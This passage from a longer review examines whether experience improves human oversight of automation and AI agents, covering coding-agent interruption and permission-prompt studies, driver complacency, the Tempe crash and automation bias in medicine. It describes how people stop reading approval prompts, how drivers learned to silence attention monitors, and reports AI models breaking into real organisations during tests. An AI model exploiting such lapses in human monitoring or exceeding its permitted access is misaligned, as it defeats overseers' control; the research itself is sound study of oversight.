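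In a usage log, that last developer's interruption would look the same as one from somebody who had been watching all along, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how much of the time people are paying attention. A user who glances at the screen every ten minutes will still catch some problems, but later. Attention may not stay high, since operators in the pasteurisation experiments monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

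Experienced developers may instead shift their effort to planning before the agent works and reviewing afterward. Park and colleagues also examined 102 online discussion threads, in which some developers described planning more carefully so that they could leave the agent unattended. In an initial sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring. People may find reviewing more interesting to discuss, so these counts are a poor guide to how they spend their time. Still, a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, also found a preference for checking at certain points. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

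In the logs collected by Baumann and colleagues, interruptions also appear to be a small part of supervision. Developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they waited for the agent to stop and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. About ten in eleven objections came after the agent had stopped. A user who learns to spot mistakes sooner could interrupt more often without making more corrections in total. The agent would waste less time on the wrong approach, but the higher interruption rate would not mean that the user was supervising more.

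Developers who give the agent more freedom don't seem to make up for it with other precautions. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy people granted in each kind of work with how often they approved various actions without close review. In 48 of 77 comparisons, people who granted more autonomy also reviewed actions less closely. Autonomy was not linked to the use of safeguards such as restricted access in any of 110 comparisons. The data are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how often people interrupted the agent. They might check fewer individual actions and still follow the work as a whole.

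Operators need to understand the work to follow it, and that understanding may also suffer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an exploratory study of 27 people, found that the six who automatically accepted an agent's changes scored 0.615 on code comprehension, compared with 0.661 for the 15 who reviewed each file. But the six had also scored lower on background ability, 0.603 compared with 0.682. Less able participants may have been more inclined to accept changes automatically, so the figures don't show that doing so reduced understanding.

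### Were the interruptions needed?

Even if experienced users watch closely and interrupt more because of what they have learned, they could be interrupting at the wrong times. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which resembles an efficiency judgement. In at least 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements, so the agent had not necessarily done anything wrong. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by experience, so any of them could account for the increase in interruptions.

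Anthropic's later analysis comes closer to measuring whether skilled steering helps. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts reached verified success, such as passing tests, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. But the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people who made good corrections were more likely to be counted as experts. Expertise here also means knowledge of the task, which a person may have on their first day with the agent.

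The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% could come from a lower criterion alone, with no change in sensitivity. A direct test would be easier with a coding agent than with a robot in a tunnel, because researchers could save a copy of the project at each interruption and let the agent continue from there without the user. If they did this with the same people at sessions 10 and 750, and also checked the turns nobody interrupted, they could tell whether practice had improved people's sensitivity.

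## When does experience make oversight worse?

Practice can also make operators worse at noticing problems. When a system nearly always succeeds, almost every check finds nothing wrong, and the operator gradually comes to see checking as a waste of time. If a robot fails without warning at one task in 200, even an operator who checks every task has a 61% chance of seeing no failures in the first 100.

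An operator is sometimes right to check less. Suppose a system fails 0.5% of the time and a check takes a minute. If a missed failure wastes an hour, skipping the check wastes 18 seconds on average, so she is right to skip it. If a missed failure wastes ten hours, skipping the check wastes three minutes on average, so she should check every time. Automation complacency does harm when an operator considers only how rarely the system fails and forgets how much a failure would matter.

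A complacent operator also misses the evidence that she should check more often. If she checks one task in ten, she will find about one failure in every 2,000 tasks. If she counts the unchecked tasks as successes, the robot will seem ten times as reliable as it is, and she will see even less reason to check. Some of the failures she missed will be discovered later, but perhaps on someone else's shift, and she may not hear about them.

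Complacency differs from losing skill through disuse because a complacent operator may still know how to handle a failure but doesn't notice it.

### Telling complacency from patience

A complacent operator may intervene as rarely and as late as a patient one, but only the patient one still notices failures. Ruth, the best of the three hypothetical operators in the earlier table, stepped in during 90 of the 100 stalls that needed help and 10 of the 100 that didn't. Suppose a year later she intervenes only half as often. She may watch as closely as before but require more evidence before stepping in, or she may require the same evidence but look at the screen only half the time.

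| Ruth after a year | Interventions | Missed | Needless | Obvious failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watching, demands more evidence | 50 | about 50 | 0 or 1 | 99% |
| Old standard, watching half the time | 50 | 55 | 5 | 50% |

The middle columns are so similar that a researcher would need hundreds of stalls to tell the two versions of Ruth apart. The difference is clear in the last column, which covers failures that look twice as serious as the usual stall that needs help. Patient Ruth lets borderline cases go but catches nearly all the obvious ones, whereas complacent Ruth misses whatever happens while she is looking away, however bad it is.

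A good test is to stage a failure that anyone watching would notice. Researchers could also pause the run and ask the operator what the robot is doing. A patient operator will know, and can probably say what she is waiting for.

### Experts are affected too

The classic account of complacency is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The manual tasks will go wrong if the operator neglects them, while the automated one usually won't. Complacency need not involve laziness, because she has a good reason to attend to the manual tasks instead.

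They also found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. One likely reason is that ordinary practice consists mostly of successes. If the operator practices for another 100 tasks with the robot that fails once in 200, she will see half a failure on average, so she mostly gets more of the experience that made her complacent.

Experts are affected too, so experience doesn't protect them, but that doesn't mean they are affected more than novices. To test whether experience makes oversight worse, researchers have to follow the same people as they get used to a system. The best place to look for such studies is research on driving.

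### Five drives through a simulated city

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive a simulated commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when necessary. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach. A gaze monitor warned drivers if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds within half a minute.

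For 22 of the participants, the car handled everything until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive, such as in heavy rain or at a difficult left turn, and alerted them to take over four seconds before it switched off. Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups faced a failure without warning. The car was heading for a construction barrier and did not respond to it or to the 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. At 30 km/h, drivers had about 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

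| Response to the failure | No limits before (22 drivers) | Announced limits before (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

A driver who passed the sign may have seen it and waited a moment for the car to brake, so passing it doesn't prove complacency. Coming within 1.5 seconds of the barrier is harder to explain that way. Nkusi and colleagues consider the failure easy for an attentive driver to control.

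Drivers who had experienced the limits reacted significantly sooner (p = 0.039), and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the limits kept them alert. This fits the idea that practice helps when it includes some trouble. But the two groups came from separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn, without random assignment. The group without limits already trusted the car more before the first drive. The difference in near misses, 8 of 22 drivers compared with 4 of 23, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19, Fisher's exact test).

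The evidence that practice made drivers less attentive is weaker still. They trusted the car more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but they looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout, perhaps because the gaze monitor kept them from looking away more. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, though Nkusi and colleagues didn't test this statistically. The main gap is that drivers met the failure only in the fifth drive, so they might have reacted just as late in the first. Ruling that out would have required a group that met the failure on its first drive.

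### A month with the same car

Studies on real roads last longer, but researchers can't stage a failure in them, so they measure attention instead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, ran two such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 drivers who had a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. The drivers were in three groups, whose cars had different versions of the software.

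IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that two of the three groups of drivers were distracted more often while using the automation in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group didn't change, but was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier trial with the same Volvo system, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning.

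People new to automation may start out unusually attentive. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* reports an experiment in which drivers appeared to pay more attention with partial automation than without it. After six to eight weeks with the car, their attention dropped on undemanding roads. This fits complacency fairly well, since the drop came where drivers were least likely to have to intervene.

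In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. If Autopilot didn't detect the driver's hands from slight movements of the steering wheel, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver ignored that, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and switched itself off for the rest of the trip.

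From the first week to the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Video recordings showed the drivers looking away and doing other things more often around the time of the reminders, so counting only the escalated warnings would wrongly suggest that they had become much more attentive. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop a warning before it escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. The longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder.

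These drivers gained system experience with the alarm rather than with the driving, which made them better at satisfying the safeguard but no safer. It is uncertain how typical they were. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked somebody out, so a few people may have strongly influenced the averages. About half of all the reminders also came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a reminder wasn't always a sign of inattention.

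### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was on its second loop of an established test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at 45 miles per hour when a woman began to cross the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers had also prevented it from braking hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator to do so.

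The operator was looking down towards her phone. According to the transport news outlet TTNews, she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Rough arithmetic supports this. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road needs about 60 metres to stop. But at night an operator might have seen the woman later than the car's sensors did.

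Until the last second, a log of the operator's interventions would have looked the same as one from a patient operator in a reliable car. Even a gaze monitor like the one in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator might not have been enough, because a five-second glance is right at the limit of its rule for single glances. Its rule for repeated glances could have caught her earlier, though.

According to the NTSB, neither the operator's experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash, so inexperience doesn't explain it. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and faults Uber for failing to guard against it. One crash can't show that her familiarity with the car made her look away, though. She had put her phone by the centre console at the start of the trip, so her distraction didn't come from attention fading over the 19 minutes,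 and some people might have done the same on their first day.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Users of AI coding agents that ask for permission see much the same prompt dozens of times a day, and their response to it may weaken simply because it is familiar. This effect, called habituation, differs from complacency because it requires only repetition, whether or not the system has been reliable. The two are hard to separate with permission prompts, because most of the prompts are both familiar and harmless.

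In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for what they knew only as a coding study, and they worked with Claude Code in a dedicated environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

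Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the other 110.

This is close to a test of whether people are patient or complacent, because someone who reads the prompts should refuse a clearly dangerous command even if she tends to say yes. Most of the testers evidently weren't reading closely, or didn't understand or care about what they read.

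Repetition within the session explains only a small part of this. If the refusal rate had stayed at its early level of 17%, about 179 testers would have refused the command instead of 143, and around 870 would still have approved it.

### Why the testers approved it

Some testers may have brought the habit with them from other work with coding agents. Others may have been careless because the workspace was artificial and held nothing they valued. A developer who approves a command that deletes files in her own project could lose a week's work. The lack of risk could have made the testers worse overseers than real users, though knowing that somebody was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

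People may also approve commands they can't interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and listed uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31. These prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products are a single line containing a raw command.

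If the prompts were uninformative, testers would refuse few of them from the start, even without habituation. But that can't explain a decline in refusals over the session if the commands were equally clear early and late. It is uncertain how well the testers could read the commands, because Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in its text but as developers in its chart caption, as reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

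Some users may have stopped refusing an agent's requests because refusing seemed pointless. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The study suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver, and warns against treating it as a sign of growing trust.

### How solid is the decline?

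The drop from 17% to 5% is the experimental result that bears most directly on experience, but it is also the hardest to assess because Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind either figure. If 100 people got the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, 5 refused it, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%, still clearly below 17%. If only 20 people did, one refused, and the true rate could be as high as 24%.

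The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Somebody who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach 50 before the dangerous one appears. Suppose that careful testers refuse the command 25% of the time and hasty ones 5%. If 60% of the early group is careful and everyone in the late group is hasty, the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% even though nobody became less attentive. Anthropic could rule this out if the vendor had randomly chosen, before each session, how many prompts would come before the dangerous command.

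Even a real decline could be a change of criterion. The published results can't rule this out, because they don't include how often testers refused harmless commands. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later. Then d′ would be 0.93 at both stages, and the testers would only have become less willing to refuse. If they kept refusing 3%, d′ would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24. More dangerous commands get through in both cases. A warning about the stakes might make testers more willing to refuse, but it would do less for those who had stopped reading the commands.

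Anthropic published the results when it announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it had already given "approval fatigue" as the reason for developing the feature. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it is a reason to want the data behind them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the quality of human review matters most for those changes.

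### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate is weak evidence of that on its own. A perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of prompts if 98% concerned harmless commands.

The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of them and so haven't lost the habit of saying no. A plan covers the direction of the work, which users often have an opinion about. They may also reject a plan just because they want something changed, which makes the two rates hard to compare. Still, the contrast fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people direct their limited attention where they expect it to make a difference. The danger is that they overlook the occasional prompt that matters as much as any plan.

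Many users deal with the repetition by turning off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Users in the file-damage reports said they did this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the testers' poor results weren't due only to the artificial workspace. But users chose the mode themselves, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

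### From one session to a career

Outside commentators have mostly accepted the finding about human reviewers. Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, thinks it is clear that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he asked for independent confirmation of another claim in the same announcement, about how well auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic reviewers missed some cases when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

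Nobody seems to have repeated the tester experiment independently. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions, but each made only 12 decisions, too few to reveal a decline over 50.

The experiment also covers only one session, so it is evidence about repetition, not expertise. A user who has stopped reading prompts by the fiftieth might start reading them again the next morning. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, trust that had grown during a drive fell slightly in the days before the next one, but it still rose over the five drives. If attention to prompts recovers only partly between sessions in the same way, users would start each session slightly less attentive than the last, and a user with a year's experience would be less careful at her first prompt of the day than a beginner. If attention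 recovers fully overnight, long experience would not reduce it in this way, and a break might be enough to restore a tired reviewer's attention.

Anthropic could distinguish these possibilities by showing the same users a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt at the start of a session, once in their first week and again months later. The test would have to include users who have since switched to auto-approval, as experienced users more often do. Because they no longer see most prompts, it would measure whether they notice a dangerous action while the agent is carrying it out.

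## Do experts judge an AI's advice better than novices do?

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI lets its mistake through, just as a developer does by approving a dangerous command. The doctor's AI only advises, so nothing happens until she decides. Accepting wrong advice corresponds to a missed intervention, and overruling correct advice corresponds to an unnecessary one.

Advice is easier to study than action because researchers can use X-rays, scans or case histories whose answers they already know, and can plant errors in the advice to see who catches them. They can therefore compare experts and novices both when the machine is right and when it is wrong, which was not possible in the tunnel experiment.

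### Screeners and students with the same aid

Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 30 certified baggage screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray pictures of cabin bags, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had a simulated detection aid, which they could switch off, set to warn them about a bag, or set to draw a red frame around the suspicious object. The aid was right 75% of the time. It sometimes flagged a harmless bag or framed the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon, but it never passed a bag with a weapon in it. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

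| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′ without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a weapon | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed when the aid reported none | 96% | 88% |

The aid helped the students and made almost no difference to the screeners, but the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The difference was significant for finding the weapon's exact position (p = 0.009). With the aid, students marked 57% of weapons correctly instead of 42%, while screeners went from 74% to 78%. Guns and knives are easy for certified screeners, as Chavaillaz and colleagues point out, so an aid for explosives might have helped them more.

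Newer studies of language models in medicine have found a similar pattern, though not consistently. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in how much intermediate and senior doctors benefited (p = 0.10), but with only 42 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

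### Agreeing with an aid without deferring to it

The last two rows of the table show compliance, which is how often a person reports a weapon when the aid does, and reliance, which is how often a person passes the bag when the aid finds nothing. The screeners scored higher than the novices on both, even though they gained less from the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected novices to score higher.

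They suggest that experts were better at estimating the aid's reliability, since the screeners' compliance of 76% almost equals the aid's accuracy of 75%. But that match isn't a sign of good judgement. If the aid's two kinds of error were equally common, 80% of the bags it flagged contained a weapon, so a perfect screener who never looked at the aid would have agreed with 80% of its alerts and all of its all-clears.

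The screeners may have agreed with the aid more often than the students did simply because they saw the same weapons it did. Among people who worked without the aid, the d′ and criterion values imply that screeners found about 76% of the weapons and stopped 6% of the harmless bags, while students found 48% and stopped 11%. If the aid had been running out of their sight, these screeners would have agreed with about 62% of its alerts and these students with about 41%. That gap of about 22 points is at least as large as the 18-point gap between the screeners and students who did see the aid. For all-clears, the expected agreement is 94% and 89%, close to the actual figures. Skill at reading X-rays can explain the whole difference, so the study is not evidence that the screeners deferred more.

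The students probably deferred too little. Anyone who had just repeated the aid's verdict would have been right about seven bags in eight, roughly as often as the screeners were with its help. The students with the aid were right about three in four. They overruled it even though they knew they weren't very good at the task. They rated their confidence at 4.4 out of 10, compared with the screeners' 7.5. In the tunnel experiment, by contrast, the novices were as confident as the experienced operators.

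Chavaillaz and colleagues don't separately report how often each group stopped a harmless bag that the aid had flagged, which researchers would need to know to measure deference directly.

### Wrong advice about a scan

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

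| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice therefore could not tell who could catch an error.

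The two columns cover different mammograms, so the difference between them in each row doesn't measure the damage done by bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues didn't test the radiologists without the AI. Suppose that, unaided, the inexperienced group would have rated 50% of the 12 mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 75%. Then wrong advice would have lowered both groups' scores by about 30 points, which would mean the experts were better at rating mammograms but no more resistant to bad advice.

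One result suggests that experienced radiologists were more resistant to the AI's errors. When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it. Their average score for this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers saw nothing wrong in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

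All three groups started from nearly the same level, so these differences can't come from the experts being better at those scans. But there were only nine readers, so each group probably had three people, and three other experts might have done worse. The false findings were also of a kind that experts can check. One was a widening at the start of an artery, and another was an artery that splits and rejoins. Both are harmless variations that a specialist will have seen many times.

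The error rate may have mattered too. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, as they are for operators who have grown complacent. The first ten mammograms gave the radiologists a little experience with the system, but that experience misled them about the cases that followed.

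### When the aid misses something

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without the prompts and 39% with them. Professional experience didn't prevent the drop, but the study included no novices, so it can't show whether their detection rate would have dropped more. The study was also small, and its organisers included an unusually high number of AI errors.

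Experts may find it harder to correct an AI's missed findings than its false alarms. If the AI mistakenly draws a frame around an artery, an expert can look at that spot and use what she knows to judge it, but if the AI misses a finding, she has to search the whole image as she would without the AI. The baggage experiment couldn't test this because its aid never missed a weapon.

Recognising a problem correctly doesn't guarantee the right decision either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors in specialist training on breast images and gave them some wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the doctors still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The opposite mistake, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that recorded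 only how doctors rated the images would have missed most of this harm.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access didn't help more. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who couldn't have found the answer may also be unable to recognise it. By contrast, a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan far more easily.

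Domain expertise seems to give partial protection against wrong AI advice. It helps most when an expert can check a specific claim against something she can see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with its errors more often. It cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI.

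### Reliance across nine countries

People untrained in a task might still treat an AI's advice with care because they know that AI systems make mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this effect among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

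They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining quiz answers, familiarity and experience. They predicted that people with no background would distrust the AI, those with a little would trust it too much, and those with the most would find a balance. Their statistical model fits this prediction. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

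The drop in switching at the highest scores is less certain than it looks from these figures. The 16% appears to be the model's estimate for a score of 1, but the highest score in the data was about 0.86, for which the same coefficients give about 19%. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three quarters of people scored below about 0.31. So for most of the sample, more background in AI went with more switching, and the downward part of the curve depends on relatively few people.

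Changing an answer after receiving advice can be reasonable. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, at least until they learn that it is no better than guessing. People who got all five practice aircraft right switched less often after AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (over 25%), which may reflect skill, confidence or both.

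A better measure is whether people switched in the right direction. Among those who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, instead of creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is the study's most direct sign that knowing about AI helps people judge its advice. But people who know more about AI may also be better educated or have tried harder, so the knowledge may not be the cause.

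### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the comparison group's followed it.

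The cadets scored higher than the public on background in AI, 0.41 compared with 0.25, and West Point teaches all of them to work with AI. But they were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though a score from five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. Background in AI made no significant difference in the same analysis, but the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

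The comparison also combines answers from 2025 with answers from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, but concede they can't prove that training explains the cadets' results.

They also report that cadets and the public rejected right advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include trials in which people had given the right answer before the AI suggested it, because the number of trials matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. For all 229 of the cadets' rejections to be genuine, their first answers would have to be wrong in almost nine out of ten rounds in which the AI was right, which is far worse than guessing. The result therefore doesn't show whether cadets are better than the public at accepting good advice.

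The cadets paid attention to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the AI or analyst had supposedly been tested extensively, but in only 4.6% when it was supposedly still in training. For the public, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The description was useless because the advice was right or wrong at random, but the cadets couldn't have known that. In real work, it would be sensible to ask how well a system has been tested.

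### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more realistic test, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

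Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points on those. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of participants used it, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

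ChatGPT-4o is no longer a current model, but its age matters less because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which may leave doctors less prepared for those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people followed more wrong advice from consistently accurate systems than from systems whose accuracy varied.

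The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to protect physicians, but it doesn't show that the training is useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Knowledge of AI may not add much by itself. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. If a colleague's mistake is as persuasive as a computer's, learning how language models fail may help a doctor decide when to be suspicious, but she will still need her medical knowledge to find the error.

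## Does expertise carry over to new AI systems, and is it being lost?

A radiologist's ability to recognise a harmless artery is useful whichever AI marks the scan, but her knowledge of one AI's typical mistakes may become useless or even misleading when the hospital installs another. Experienced people will therefore be better overseers of new systems only if the relevant part of their experience carries over and years of working with AI have not eroded their own skill.

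### When experience produces good intuition

Experienced supervisors sometimes act on a feeling that something is wrong without being able to say what. Kahneman and Klein came from opposed schools of psychology, one that documents errors of judgement and one that studies skilled people at work, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting such feelings. The environment must be regular enough for the signs a person sees to predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

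A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, good players lose many hands, but the best move reliably improves their chances, so they can learn to recognise it. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with predicting the price of a single share, where they think people can learn almost nothing, even from long experience.

AI agents probably meet the first condition as long as the model stays the same. An agent may handle the same request differently on different days, but a developer can still learn that certain behaviour usually ends badly, much as a poker player learns which hands to fold.

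The second condition holds only for some failures. If an agent's change breaks the program, a test may fail within seconds, and the developer learns whether her suspicion was right. If the change opens a security hole, she may find out months later or never. Even an AI company can learn of serious failures late. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations, the first in April, and the company discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026.

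The same developer could therefore have excellent intuition about broken code and none about security. She might not notice the difference because, as Kahneman and Klein also warn, confidence is not a reliable sign of being right.

### A new model every seven weeks

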